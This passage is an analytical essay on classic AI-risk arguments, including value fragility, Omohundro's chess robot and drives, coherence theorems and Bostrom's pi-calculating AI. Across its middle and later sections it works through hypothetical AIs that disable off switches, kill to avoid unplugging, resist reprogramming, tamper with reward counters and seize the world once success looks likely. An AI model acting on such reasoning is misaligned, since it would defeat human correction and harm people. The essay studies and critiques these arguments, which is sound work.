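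The fragility premise is that an AI with 95 percent of a description of human values can achieve far less than 95 percent of the benefit. If the benefit were proportional, the complexity of human values would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. According to Arbital, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value. For example, it might understand everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to experience it.

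Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* gives the example of boredom, meaning the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Suppose an AI scores each hour of experience from 0 to 10 and acts to maximize the total over a million hours. It tries a thousand different experiences, finds one that scores 10, and repeats it for the remaining 999,000 hours. This earns at least 9,990,000 points, while a varied life that averages 8 points an hour earns 8,000,000. The AI chooses repetition even if its scoring otherwise matches human tastes, because nothing in the scoring penalizes doing the same thing again.

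A commenter on *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, the longer version of a 2011 paper by Yudkowsky, argued that efficient optimizers do exhibit boredom when they explore a mostly unknown space. The AI in the example does this for a thousand hours, but only to get a higher score, and it stops when further searching is no longer worthwhile. A person who values novelty for its own sake would still want something new then.

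Yudkowsky claimed that there is more than one value whose omission alone could be disastrous, not that every omission would be. The premise also assumes that one set of goals determines almost everything that happens. If people and many different machines still shared control of the future, an omission from one machine's goals would do much less damage. Fragility therefore matters most for the kind of AI he and Bostrom feared, one that becomes powerful enough to achieve whatever goals it has.

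### Whether complex values are harder to build in

If all three premises are true, human values are hard to write down and therefore hard to build into the classical design, but not necessarily into every other design. The instruction "find the telephone directory on that shelf and copy it" is short, even though a full description of the directory's text is long. Similarly, if an AI can get the information about human values from humans, the programmers may not have to write much themselves, even though a full description of the values would be long.

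For this reason, Arbital's thesis rules out only simple goals that programmers specify directly, and it allows methods that have the AI work out what people want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes one such method, in which an AI would pursue what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agree. Yudkowsky did not expect programmers to code this in the ordinary way and spoke of "choosing and teaching" a generally intelligent AI to work it out.

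Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, likewise recommended "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values". He thought the complexity of human values made learning them necessary, and he disagreed with Hibbard about how hard that would be.

Hibbard's side can point to how well machines have learned other complex things. Arbital compares coding worthwhile happiness by hand to writing a rule that recognizes cats in pictures, and calls both impossible. But programs learn to recognize cats from examples. Hibbard noted in his 2014 book that a Microsoft system could recognize thousands of kinds of objects in images. Nobody wrote a definition for each kind. The cat comparison supports the claim that values are hard to write down, but it weakens the claim that they are hard to build in.

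Yudkowsky's answer was that the labelled examples fit too many rules. This can't be the whole answer, because a set of cat photographs also fits an enormous number of rules, and programs usually learn a good one anyway. For the objection to work, something must make learning values harder than learning to recognize cats.

One reason he gave is that the boundaries of value concepts depend on everything else people care about. He noted that a photograph contains no tag marking whether it is a positive example. People reject the molecular smiley face as a smile because of what they want the AI to do, and might classify it differently for another purpose. The *Mona Lisa* is only paint, but someone sorting artworks would probably count her as smiling.

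Yudkowsky also used the case of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support was the subject of a long legal dispute. An AI that learned from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not work out whether turning off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the labels on the pictures contain no information about the question. The example is strong, but it shows a limit on what a few labelled pictures can teach, and an AI with access to people's arguments about such cases would have much more to learn from.

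Arbital gives another reason, which is that values may generalise to new problems less well than factual reasoning does. Natural selection favoured humans who could find fruit trees and notice who was plotting against them, and their descendants worked out general relativity. Arbital attributes this to a simple core of factual reasoning, which includes preferring simple explanations and updating on evidence. Getting many practical questions right was enough for humans to acquire that core. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may still fail on a fourth. Arbital adds that programmers should be suspicious of an AI whose moral answers have no apparent source, because it may have learned to say whatever makes them trust it.

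The last difficulty is correction. When a program mistakes a dog for a cat, someone can label the picture correctly and train the program again. Yudkowsky argued that this fails for an AI that becomes superintelligent, because it couldn't make molecular smiley faces until its trainers could no longer correct it. By then, their frowns would count for little to the AI against a vast number of smiley faces. This argument depends on the AI's abilities growing suddenly. If they grew slowly, or if the AI accepted correction after it became powerful, people could catch the error as they would a mislabelled dog.

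These arguments change what the ease claim means for an AI that learns its goal. The trainers might do the same work whether they wanted it to value smiles or human happiness, since either way they would collect examples, label them and run the training program. But a team that wants a working AI with any goal can accept whatever rule the AI learns, while a team that wants an AI with human values needs the right rule. If fragility holds, a nearly right rule may be no better than a completely wrong one.

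Of the two machines from 2001, only Hibbard's got its goal from data. Hibbard wanted the machine to value human happiness, but Yudkowsky thought that after training it would value tiny smiling faces. If he was right, an AI can end up with a simple goal that no programmer wrote, because the training data did not fully specify the complex goal its builders intended.

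## Omohundro's chess robot and explicit utility functions

Hibbard wanted a machine to learn a goal too complicated to write down, whereas Omohundro argued that a machine could be dangerous even with a goal that looks easy to write down, such as playing good chess. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources. He repeated the example that March in a ten-minute talk in Memphis. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he compares the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. He used the example again in a book chapter that he posted on his company's site, Self-Aware Systems, as *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012).

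He also argued that an AI whose goals are implicit in its code will eventually work out what they are and represent them as a utility function. The ease claim depends on a classical design that few AI systems have, but if Omohundro was right, powerful systems would adopt that design themselves.

### From playing chess to protecting the plug

The robot's utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players, and doesn't include electricity, money or people. If the robot plays 1,000 games a year, wins 90 percent of them and expects to run for ten years, it expects 9,000 wins and compares every plan with that figure.

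If there is a 30 percent chance that its owner will unplug it for good tomorrow, the robot expects only 0.7 × 9,000 = 6,300 wins. Disabling the switch might take the time it needs for ten wins, which leaves 8,990, so the robot disables the switch. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that if the robot believes a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop him permanently, because its utility function gives murder no negative weight.

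Self-improvement also increases the number of games the robot can expect to win. If it spends its first month studying its own search algorithm, it gives up 75 wins. If the study raises its success rate to 95 percent, it expects about 9,420 wins over the remaining 119 months, compared with 9,000 over the full 120 months without the study. The robot could also use money to buy chess books and tutoring, and other people's computers to examine more moves, so it has a reason to rob banks and break into networks.

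The robot also has a reason to keep its goal. If someone reprograms it to spend half its time on checkers, it will win only about 4,500 games of chess. The reprogrammed robot would not object, but the present robot decides whether to resist, and it judges the change only by its effect on chess.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something in its goals counteracts them. He did not think patching the goals case by case would work. In the 2012 chapter, a programmer gives the robot a strong aversion to coming within ten feet of a cash machine. The robot still has a use for money, so it robs people just outside that distance. If the programmer makes it wrong to take things by force, the robot may hire someone else to do it.

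Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled the argument about resources mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divided the universe into regions and gave the agent a utility function that scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. The agent's resources determine what it can do in each region. An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gets the same score. They proved that if the agent can carry out a project in such a region with spare resources, and the project returns at least the resources it uses, then adding the project never lowers the agent's total score. Any surplus can go to the regions it cares about.

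For example, suppose the robot's utility function covers only a region containing a chessboard, where one unit of hardware brings ten wins and each further unit brings five more. Before play starts, the robot could use its one unit to tear up a neighboring garden and end up with three. Leaving the garden alone brings 10 wins, and destroying it brings 10 + 5 + 5 = 20. Even if the utility function valued an intact garden as much as 8 wins, leaving it alone would score only 18.

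Critics such as Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall had argued that cooperation and trade are useful subgoals too, so powerful AI systems would tend to behave ethically. The agent in the model does trade, but only while it gains more from trade than from force. However, the model assumes that the agent already has a utility function over states of the world, so it shows what such an agent would do but not whether anybody will build one.

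### What Omohundro said about difficulty

None of this shows that an AI that plays chess is easier to build than one with human values. Omohundro concluded that a goal can look harmless and still lead to harm, which would be true even if the chess goal were extremely hard to install. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he explained that he used chess because the goal is simple to understand and seems harmless.

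In his one remark about simple goals in the Memphis talk, Omohundro said that one might try to describe goals like playing chess directly, but that realistic situations involve conflicting goals. He was comparing a single goal with several that a machine must weigh against one another, such as chess and checkers. He ended by calling for both intelligence and human values in AI, but did not discuss how hard it would be to supply the values.

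Omohundro came closer to Bostrom's worry about careless builders in a talk at Stanford the previous October. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) said that computer architects would naturally tend to build a system that tries to maximize its own performance, and that this would be extremely dangerous because the system would take no account of harm to others. He attributed this tendency to how computer architects think about their work, and did not compare how much work it would take to install different goals.

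Omohundro's 2012 chapter contains parts of the comparison. He wrote that it is much easier to describe the behaviour we want from a system than to anticipate all the bad behaviour, and that philosophers have struggled for thousands of years to identify human values precisely. Both remarks suggest that a safe goal is hard to write down, but he didn't say that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build.

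Omohundro (2013) came closest to the claim a year after Bostrom's paper. In *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, he denied that harmful systems are harder to design than safe ones, and wrote that "it's easy to design simple utility functions that would be extremely harmful". He listed seven kinds of harmful system, including a "greedy" system, which gets utility from controlling as much matter and energy as possible, and a "destructive" one, which gets utility from using up energy as fast as it can. He argued that once designs for powerful systems are widely available, turning one into a harmful system would take only simple changes to its utility function.

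This version of the claim applies to someone who already has a working machine of the classical design. It compares harmful systems with safe ones, rather than simple goals with human values. Omohundro's list of harmful systems includes "sloppy" ones, whose builders meant them to be safe but made mistakes, and these might have very complicated goals.

In his 2016 post, Omohundro wrote that he had seen no evidence that creating goals that match human values is extremely hard, although simple proposals tend to produce the same bad behaviour in a more complicated form. This view is compatible with human values being harder to install than a chess goal, but he did not expect the difference to be enormous.

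### How a buried goal might become explicit

Omohundro meant this argument to cover any sufficiently powerful AI, including one without a separate utility function. In Memphis, he accepted that the first builders might leave an AI's goals implicit in an algorithm, but he thought the AI would have a reason to make them explicit.

An AI that can foresee the effects of its actions will notice that a change to its own code affects everything it does afterwards. A better algorithm will keep helping it, but a change that slightly alters its goals will keep making it work against its present ones. Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books and, after an accidental mutation or a suggestion from an arsonist, starts burning them. The AI's later versions will also change themselves, and they can protect the present goals only if they know what those are. So the AI should state its goals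 clearly before it starts changing itself.

A robot's goals can conflict, so a list of them is not enough. A robot that values both chess and checkers has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Suppose its utility function gives 3 points for a win at chess and 1 for a win at checkers. The robot will then play checkers only if it can win more than three games in the time it needs to win one game of chess.

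Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, described the result as convergence on an architecture from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of economics. In 1944, von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that if an agent's choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, those choices maximize the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to meet these conditions because inconsistency wastes their resources.

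### The money pump

The standard illustration is a money pump, a series of trades that takes all the money of an agent with inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap something for a thing it prefers. It starts with C and $100. A trader offers it B in exchange for C and $1, then A for B and $1, then C for A and $1. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with C again and $97. After 33 rounds it has C and $1, and one more swap leaves it with B and no money.

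No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A). An agent with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C would spend $2 to move from C to B and then to A, but would refuse to trade A, which it values most, for C.

An agent with inconsistent preferences can also waste its own resources. Omohundro gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving between the three cities, wasting time and energy. He argued that rivals in business and in nature find and exploit such faults, which puts pressure on people and animals to become more consistent. But evolution corrects only the faults that something is exploiting now. An AI examining its own code could look for every fault that anyone might ever exploit, and remove them all if the repairs didn't take too many resources.

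The money pump shows that the agent must change its preferences, but not how. If the agent gives up its preference for C over A, it ranks the three A, B, C. If it gives up A over B, the ranking is B, C, A, and if it gives up B over C, the ranking is C, A, B. Each change stops the pump, but each gives the agent a different favourite. An AI that made its conflicting goals consistent in this way might end up with an explicit goal that nobody had chosen.

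An agent also doesn't have to rank everything to be safe from a money pump. Suppose it prefers a holiday with a free breakfast to the same holiday without one, and has no preference between either of these and a new bicycle. If it trades the holiday with breakfast for the bicycle, and then the bicycle for the holiday without breakfast, it ends up with a worse holiday than it started with. It can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than something it has already given up. Its preferences still fit no utility function, because the function would have to give the bicycle the same number as each holiday, and so give both holidays the same number, even though the agent prefers one of them.

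Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* examines the broader argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility because it will avoid exploitation, and concludes that the argument fails. Even if the argument succeeded, it would give less support than it seems to for the claim that AI with simple goals is easier to build, because Omohundro's argument is about a machine that already has goals, simple or complicated, and later makes them explicit.

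### Chess programs that search only the board

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a December 2018 blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, argues that the chess robot example is itself mistaken. The designers of a chess program define the space it searches, which consists of positions and legal moves, and winning has a meaning only inside that space. More computing power lets the program search the space better, but cannot lead it to a plan outside the space, such as stopping someone from unplugging it. If the designers widen the space to include actions in the physical world, the program may find harmful ones. The post compares this to teaching chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, and says nobody should be surprised when the drone kills its opponent.

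The objection is correct about ordinary chess programs. They have become far stronger than any human player without showing Omohundro's drives. In terms of the classical design, their world model predicts only what will happen on the board.

A participant in an online discussion of these arguments sketched how a chess program could harm other programs without knowing that they exist. Programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, search a branching tree of possible moves that can fill a computer's memory. The operating system may then shut down other programs to free some. If the chess program plays better with the extra memory, training could reinforce a style of search that fills the memory early in the game. The commenter conceded that this might not work, depending on details of the algorithm, and a programmer could prevent it by limiting the program's memory.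 Even if it did work, filling the memory would be a side effect that training happened to reward, and the program would have no subgoal of acquiring memory.

Omohundro's robot is different because he stipulated that it acts in the world and foresees the consequences. Winning at chess doesn't require such a machine. For the robot to be a realistic danger, someone would have to build an AI with broad knowledge of the world and then give it the goal of winning chess games.

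### Any behaviour fits some utility function

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) disputed the step from consistency to single-mindedness. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the full history of a universe in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. The circular trader also counts as consistent if its utility function assigns 1 to the history in which it trades in circles until its money runs out, because it then loses nothing it values.

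This works because the utility function covers complete histories. If it covers only snapshots of the world, and the agent values money, then having C and $97 is worse than having C and $100. But Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI's utility function would be limited to snapshots, which also cannot capture everything people care about.

Shah later explained the point with a deterministic universe that an AI can predict exactly. An AI that kills people for their resources should be just as dangerous there. But without gambles, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires little more than that an AI that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C, and nobody could infer a threat to humanity from that. Inferring one requires the further premise that the AI cares about how the world turns out. Shah thought people might well build such an AI, and objected only to the idea that the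 theorem proves they will.

Defenders of coherence arguments mostly accepted Shah's logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goal-directed behaviour. Others replied that coherence arguments had always been about agents that pursue goals and how such agents must handle uncertainty. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any history of behaviour is compatible with some utility function. Katja Grace (2021) still argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that these arguments imply a pressure towards pursuing goals, which is weaker than a proof that every advanced AI will do so.

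By 2026, a defender of the older argument was pointing to how AI is trained. In reinforcement learning, the trainers usually score a program on what it achieves. A program that runs in circles scores badly, so training removes the habit, even if some peculiar utility function over histories would rank it highly. Another participant answered that this is a good argument, but that it supplies the premise Shah had said was missing, a reason to expect AI to care about outcomes. By then Shah had become more inclined to expect powerful AI to be goal-directed, because he thought reinforcement learning with large neural networks was more likely to produce such AI than he had once believed.

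The argument from training is more convincing than the money pump because it describes something developers do. It doesn't depend on an AI rewriting itself with an explicit utility function, so it gives no support to the idea that an AI's goal is stored in one place, where a programmer could have written a different one.

### How easy the chess goal is

A program can check from a list of moves whether a game ended in checkmate, so the rules of chess define a win exactly. The goal "win as many games as possible against good players" is harder to define. If a good player is one with a high rating, the robot could build an opponent that beats everyone else and always resigns to the robot. The programmers must also decide whose wins count. In the 2012 chapter, Omohundro listed several possibilities, including games by the original program on its original hardware, games by improved versions or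 copies, and good chess by any system anywhere. The choice affects the robot's drives. For example, if only the original program's wins count, the robot has no reason to rewrite itself, but it has a very strong reason to keep that program running.

Omohundro pointed out in Memphis that if a chess robot's utility depends on the number in a register that counts its wins, the robot can increase the number without playing. A loop that adds one to the register a million times a second raises the number far faster than playing 1,000 games a year. His solution was to define the utility function by what the designers want to happen in the world. This removes the incentive to tamper with the register, but the robot then needs a way to tell from its sensors and records whether a real game against a real opponent took place, and the rules of chess don't specify how to do that.

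Programmers can give an ordinary chess program its goal with almost no work. They score a win as 1 point, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the program searches for moves that lead to the highest score. The goal is harmless there because the program can only choose chess moves. Omohundro's robot needs the same goal attached to a general model of the physical world, which must include chess games, opponents and the robot itself. Omohundro did not explain how programmers would attach it. In the classical design, they could write a function over the states in the model, but they would have to know which parts of the model represent a game of chess.

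## Bostrom's AI that calculates digits of pi

Bostrom used the example of an AI that calculates digits of pi in three works between 2012 and 2014, when he compared simple goals with more complex ones. Pi's decimal digits go on forever without a repeating pattern, and mathematicians have known for centuries how to calculate them to any length. If any goal is easy to give an AI, this one should be, because it seems to require only a computer. A robot built to win at chess also needs opponents, and its programmers have to specify what counts as one.

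### How Bostrom's wording changed

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom claimed twice, without argument, that AI with simple goals is easier to build than AI with human values. In a footnote, he denied that the orthogonality thesis makes goals easy to install and referred readers to 2011 papers by Yudkowsky and Daniel Dewey on the problem of installing them. Since the thesis doesn't guarantee that anyone could install the goal of calculating pi, the claim that simple goals are easier needs separate support.

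Two years later, in chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeated the 2012 sentence almost word for word and supported it by asking readers to compare two programs. One measures how many digits of pi a machine has calculated and stored in memory. The other reliably measures how far the world has achieved something more meaningful, such as human flourishing or global justice. The first is easy to write, and the second would be very hard. He concluded that a meaningless goal is "easier for humans to code and easier for an AI to learn". A programmer who wanted to get an AI working as quickly as possible, and didn't much care what it did as long as it looked impressively intelligent, would therefore choose this kind of goal for a seed AI. A seed AI is an early AI that can improve itself into a much more capable one.

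In chapter 8, Bostrom repeated the 2012 paper's conclusion but changed "probably technically easier" to "in fact technically a lot easier". He inferred from it that, without a special effort, the first superintelligence may have some such "random or reductionistic" final goal. The 2012 paper does not contain this forecast. He then argued that an AI with this kind of goal would often have reason to gather unlimited resources, and concluded that humanity could quickly become extinct.

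By December 2014 his wording was milder again. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible "may be relatively easy for us to program" but would be unlikely to make a superintelligence safe. He contrasted it with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which he called far beyond anyone's ability to code at the time. This comparison is more lopsided than the one in 2012, because an AI with the values of one ordinary, selfish person would also have human-like values, and building it might be much easier than working out the idealized wishes of the whole species.

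In the same paper, Bostrom suggested that if people can't code an ideal goal in time, they could look for a simpler one that is easier to code and has some chance of an acceptable result. He called this fallback a Hail Mary approach, after the desperate long pass in American football. In one version, people would build an AI that wants AIs elsewhere in the universe to make a "cookie", a small object that takes few resources to make, such as a particular one-megabyte data file. In exchange, it would offer those AIs some influence over its actions, and some of them might happen to care about creatures like us. The plan requires bargains between AIs that never communicate.

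Bostrom's reason for making the cookie a data file also applies to pi. He thought programmers might be able to specify and recognize a data structure without deciding what the physical world is made of. An older version of the plan, in which the AI would copy physical structures built by aliens, seemed to require code for basic concepts such as space, time and matter. The digits of pi are also a data structure, which is a reason to expect them to be easier to specify than sand or paperclips.

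### A utility function for pi

Let U be the number of correct leading digits of pi in the AI's memory at some later time T. A short program in the Python language can compute it:

```
def U(memory):
    score = 0
    for stored, correct in zip(memory, pi_digits()):
        if stored != correct:
            break
        score = score + 1
    return score
```

The program goes through the stored digits one at a time, compares each with the correct digit, and stops at the first mistake. If the memory holds 3, 1, 4, 1, 6, the score is 4, because the fifth digit of pi is 5. The routine that supplies the correct digits, here called `pi_digits`, can also be short. In 1706 William Jones published a formula that John Machin had discovered:

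π = 16 × arctan(1/5) − 4 × arctan(1/239)

where arctan(x) is the endless sum x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 and so on. Four terms of the sum for 1/5 and one term of the sum for 1/239 already give 3.14159, and a program that keeps adding terms can supply as many digits as anyone wants. Nobody has a formula like this for human flourishing.

Now suppose the AI has to choose between two plans. The cautious plan has a 90 percent chance of leaving 10¹² correct digits in memory at time T, and the ambitious plan has a 50 percent chance of leaving 10¹³. If a plan fails, the memory will be empty. The cautious plan's expected utility is 0.9 × 10¹² = 9 × 10¹¹, and the ambitious plan's is 0.5 × 10¹³ = 5 × 10¹². The AI chooses the ambitious plan, and would do so even if that plan's chance of success were only 10 percent, because its expected utility would still be higher, at 10¹².

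The programmers may have wanted a less reckless AI. They could have scored the number of zeros in the digit count instead, so that 10¹² digits are worth 12 points, 10¹³ are worth 13, and an empty memory is worth nothing. The cautious plan would then score 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and the ambitious one 0.5 × 13 = 6.5, so the AI would choose the cautious plan. Both scoring rules reward more digits, and both fit in a few lines of code. The instruction "calculate digits of pi" doesn't specify which to use, so in choosing a rule the programmers would decide how much risk the AI takes, even if they never thought about risk.

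The AI uses the same arithmetic to decide how to treat people. Suppose that working peacefully with its owners gives it a 99 percent chance of 10¹⁵ digits, and that seizing the world's factories and data centres would give it 10²⁰ digits if it succeeded and none if it failed. Peaceful work then yields an average of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ digits. If the AI thinks its chance of seizing everything is one in a million, the attempt yields an average of 10¹⁴ digits, so it goes on working. Once it puts the chance above about one in 100,000, it attacks, even though its goal has not changed. Bostrom had warned in 2012 that an AI like this could cooperate as long as cooperation brought more decimals, and that its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" when it expected more from destroying the human species.

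Capping U at 10¹² digits would not make the AI content, because it can never be completely sure that it has succeeded. Bostrom makes the same argument about an AI that must make a fixed number of paperclips. If the AI is 99.99 percent sure that all 10¹² digits are correct, and another calculation on new hardware would raise that to 99.9999 percent, then the new hardware raises the expected value of U by 0.000099 × 10¹², or 99 million digits. U has no penalty for using more hardware, so the AI never has a reason to stop checking.

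### Which digits, in which memory

A record holder quoted in *How to determine if a record breaking calculation of pi is accurate* (2013) explained that people normally compare their results with the known digits, but someone setting a new record has nothing to compare them with. The function U avoids this problem by calculating pi itself, so checking 10¹³ digits this way takes at least as much work as calculating them.

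The AI can't do that for every plan it considers, and while it is planning, the digits it would need to check don't exist yet. It has to work from a prediction, such as that a new machine will hold 10¹³ correct digits. In the classical design, the utility function must turn this prediction into a number without reading any digits. The short program above can't do that because it measures a memory that already exists. The programmers would have to find the part of the AI's world model that represents its memory and attach the score to that.

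The chess robot's programmers faced a harder version of this problem, because they had to work out which parts of its world model represented a game. The pi machine's programmers built its memory and know where it is, so they can define U by pointing to one particular disk, as long as the machine stays as they built it.

A self-improving AI won't stay as its programmers built it, so it matters which stored digits the definition counts. Suppose the original disk holds 10¹² digits. If only that disk counts, the ambitious plan can never score more than 10¹², so it is worth 0.5 × 10¹² and the AI chooses the cautious plan instead. The AI would also have a strong reason to guard that ageing disk and no reason to fill any other. If any memory counts, digits stored by other people count too. Ordinary programs had calculated 100 trillion digits of pi by 2022, so the AI could score 10¹⁴ without doing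 anything, provided somebody kept the files.

The natural compromise is to count whatever memory belongs to the AI, but then the programmers have to define the AI. Bostrom pointed out that software agents might copy themselves, swap memories and rewrite their own personalities, until a population of them resembled a "functional soup" more than a set of separate individuals. He also noted that an agent may have to translate its goal into new terms if its basic picture of the world changes. An AI that first represented the world as files and addresses, and later in terms of physics, would have to decide which arrangements of matter count as a stored digit. It would decide using its present goal, which the programmers wrote before the question came up.

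The word "stored" also needs a careful definition. A file containing Machin's formula and a few lines of code determines every digit of pi, so if U accepted compressed files, the AI could claim any score with a file smaller than a short email. The programmers presumably want the digits written out one by one.

The AI might also tamper with the counter. For example, it could replace `pi_digits` with a routine that always returns 0 and then fill its memory with zeros, so that the altered counter reports an enormous score. Whether this plan succeeds depends on the goal the programmers gave the AI. If the planner scores predicted memories with the original function, the plan scores zero, because pi begins with 3. If the goal is to make the counter report as large a number as possible, the plan works very well, and the AI no longer needs to calculate pi.

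In his book, Bostrom observed that the goal of seeking a reward signal is easy to specify in code, because programmers routinely use reinforcement learning. But a powerful AI with this goal would take control of the signal and hold it at its maximum, which Bostrom called wireheading. Because this goal is easy to specify, it is a problem for the pi example. A programmer who wanted the easiest goal might choose a reward signal instead of digits of pi.

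Despite these difficulties, giving an AI the goal of calculating pi is much easier than giving it the goal of human flourishing. The programmers could choose an answer to each question about disks, copies and counters, and many of the answers would produce an AI that fills some memory with some digits. A careless programmer would accept any of these AIs, but someone who wants an AI to promote human flourishing has to be more careful about the details.

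### From measuring a goal to building an AI

The argument in chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* moves from how hard it is to write two measuring programs to how hard it is to build two AIs. With the missing step added, it runs as follows:

1. It is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a machine has calculated and stored.
2. It is very hard to write a program that reliably measures human flourishing.
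3. The easier it is to write a program that measures a goal, the easier it is to build an AI that has that goal as its final goal.
4. Therefore, it is easier to build an AI whose final goal is digits of pi than one whose final goal is human flourishing.

The statements about the two programs are very plausible, and the worked example supports them. But they are about writing down a goal and measuring progress toward it, while the conclusion is about building an AI, which also includes installing the goal. Only the third statement, which Bostrom left implicit, connects them to the conclusion.

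The third statement is roughly true for the classical design, which has a slot for a utility function. The counting program must still be adapted to score predictions, but this is much easier for pi than for flourishing. There is less reason to believe the statement for other designs. For example, a digital copy of a human brain would have human values without anyone writing a program to measure them. A goal that is easy to measure can also be hard to install in an AI.

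How much easier the pi machine is to build depends on how hard it is to install any goal. Suppose that writing down pi takes a day, writing down human flourishing takes ten years, and securely installing either goal takes a month. The pi machine is then about 120 times quicker to finish. If secure installation takes 20 years instead, the pi machine takes about 20 years and the other takes 30. The pi machine is still easier, but few people would call it "a lot easier". The 2012 footnote allowed that installing goals might be hard in general, and the 2014 comparison of two programs doesn't show how hard.

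Bostrom's remark that a simple goal is "easier for an AI to learn" extends the claim beyond the classical design to an AI that acquires its goal through feedback. The counting program could supply the feedback, for example by rewarding the AI every hour for each new digit. But even accurate feedback doesn't guarantee that the AI will adopt the goal of calculating digits. It might instead pursue the reward, or something else that accompanied the digits during training. Bostrom gave no separate reason in this passage why a simple goal would be easier to learn.

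Bostrom's forecast about the first superintelligence also assumes that its builders won't make a special effort over its goal, and that a goal like calculating pi is a good way to get an AI working. The second assumption is doubtful. An ordinary program can calculate trillions of digits without knowing anything about the world, so a programmer who wanted to see impressively intelligent behaviour would learn little from the digits. To bring out general ability, the programmer would probably give the AI a wide range of tasks, and success at many of those is harder to measure.

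### Goertzel's objection and Muehlhauser's reply

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who chaired a company called Novamente, immediately objected to the ease claim when Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, asked him about Bostrom's paper. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) contains their messages about it from April into May of that year. Goertzel allowed that the orthogonality thesis might be true, but asked who cares about possibility "in principle". He thought the important question was whether any level of intelligence is likely to go with any goal in practice, and he doubted it.

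He proposed an alternative, the Interdependency Thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are "in practice highly and subtly interdependent", so the probability of an agent having a given goal depends heavily on how intelligent it is. On this view, pointless goals might be common among simple machines and extremely rare among superintelligences. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since an extremely rare machine is still possible, but it is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's later forecast about the first superintelligence.

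Goertzel then quoted the sentence about the decimals of pi from Bostrom's conclusion and wrote that "he gives no evidence for this assertion". That is true of the 2012 paper. The comparison of two programs in Bostrom's book is partial evidence, because it gives a reason to think the calculation of pi is easier to measure.

Goertzel doubted the assertion because calculating pi is fairly simple and doesn't need superintelligence, so he thought it may be a very unlikely goal for a superintelligence. He predicted that if somebody tried to build a superintelligence with this goal and connected it to the real world, the goal would very likely be subverted and the system would end up pursuing something "less idiotic".

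Calculating pi doesn't need a superintelligence, but calculating as many digits as possible could use any amount of intelligence. A reader who commented on the dialogue agreed that a program for pi is only a line of code, but noted that people still invent faster algorithms, prove theorems about its digits and build special supercomputers to calculate it, which takes knowledge from many sciences. An AI with the goal of calculating more digits could use all of that knowledge. These examples also make the objection's other claim, that an intelligent being must find the goal idiotic, less obvious.

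The prediction of subversion is the more important half, because if Goertzel is right, nobody could build the AI in Bostrom's example, however easy its goal was to write. Muehlhauser replied that he was confused about why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and change it. Almost any agent has a reason to keep its present goals, as Omohundro had argued about the chess robot. The AI that calculates pi would judge a change of goal only by how many digits it would lose. To call the goal stupid, it would already need to care about some other standard.

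This is a good reply to the idea that the AI would reason its way out of its goal, but it covers only changes that the AI foresees and can prevent. A seed AI starts out weak, and it might alter its goal by accident before it can predict what its changes will do. Goertzel may have had something like this in mind when he complained that Bostrom treated intelligence as though it existed in a mathematical vacuum. He did not describe how the AI's goal would be subverted, so it is hard to judge how likely that is.

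The paper that Muehlhauser was defending also lists situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose. In one of Bostrom's examples, agents can see one another's goals and won't make deals with an agent they can't trust. The pi machine might then gain more digits by making itself truly want to keep its promises, which would make its goal a little less idiotic. In another example, part of a utility function takes a lot of resources to store and seldom makes a difference, so the agent may delete it. Deleting part of a rule for counting digits would save almost nothing because the rule is so short, but a long description of human values might contain many rarely used parts. Bostrom did not make this comparison, but it suggests that a simple goal could be easier to keep as well as easier to write.

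Muehlhauser suggested that the word "intelligence" was getting in the way and offered "optimization power" instead, meaning an agent's ability to steer the world towards whatever it prefers, across many preferences and environments. He wrote that what humans want is complex and fragile, so a superhuman AI would almost certainly steer towards something else. Goertzel answered that describing a superhuman mind as an optimizer is like a dog describing a human as an "eating and mating power", which is partly accurate but leaves out most of what the human does. He wasn't confident that anyone could usefully describe such a mind as optimizing anything.

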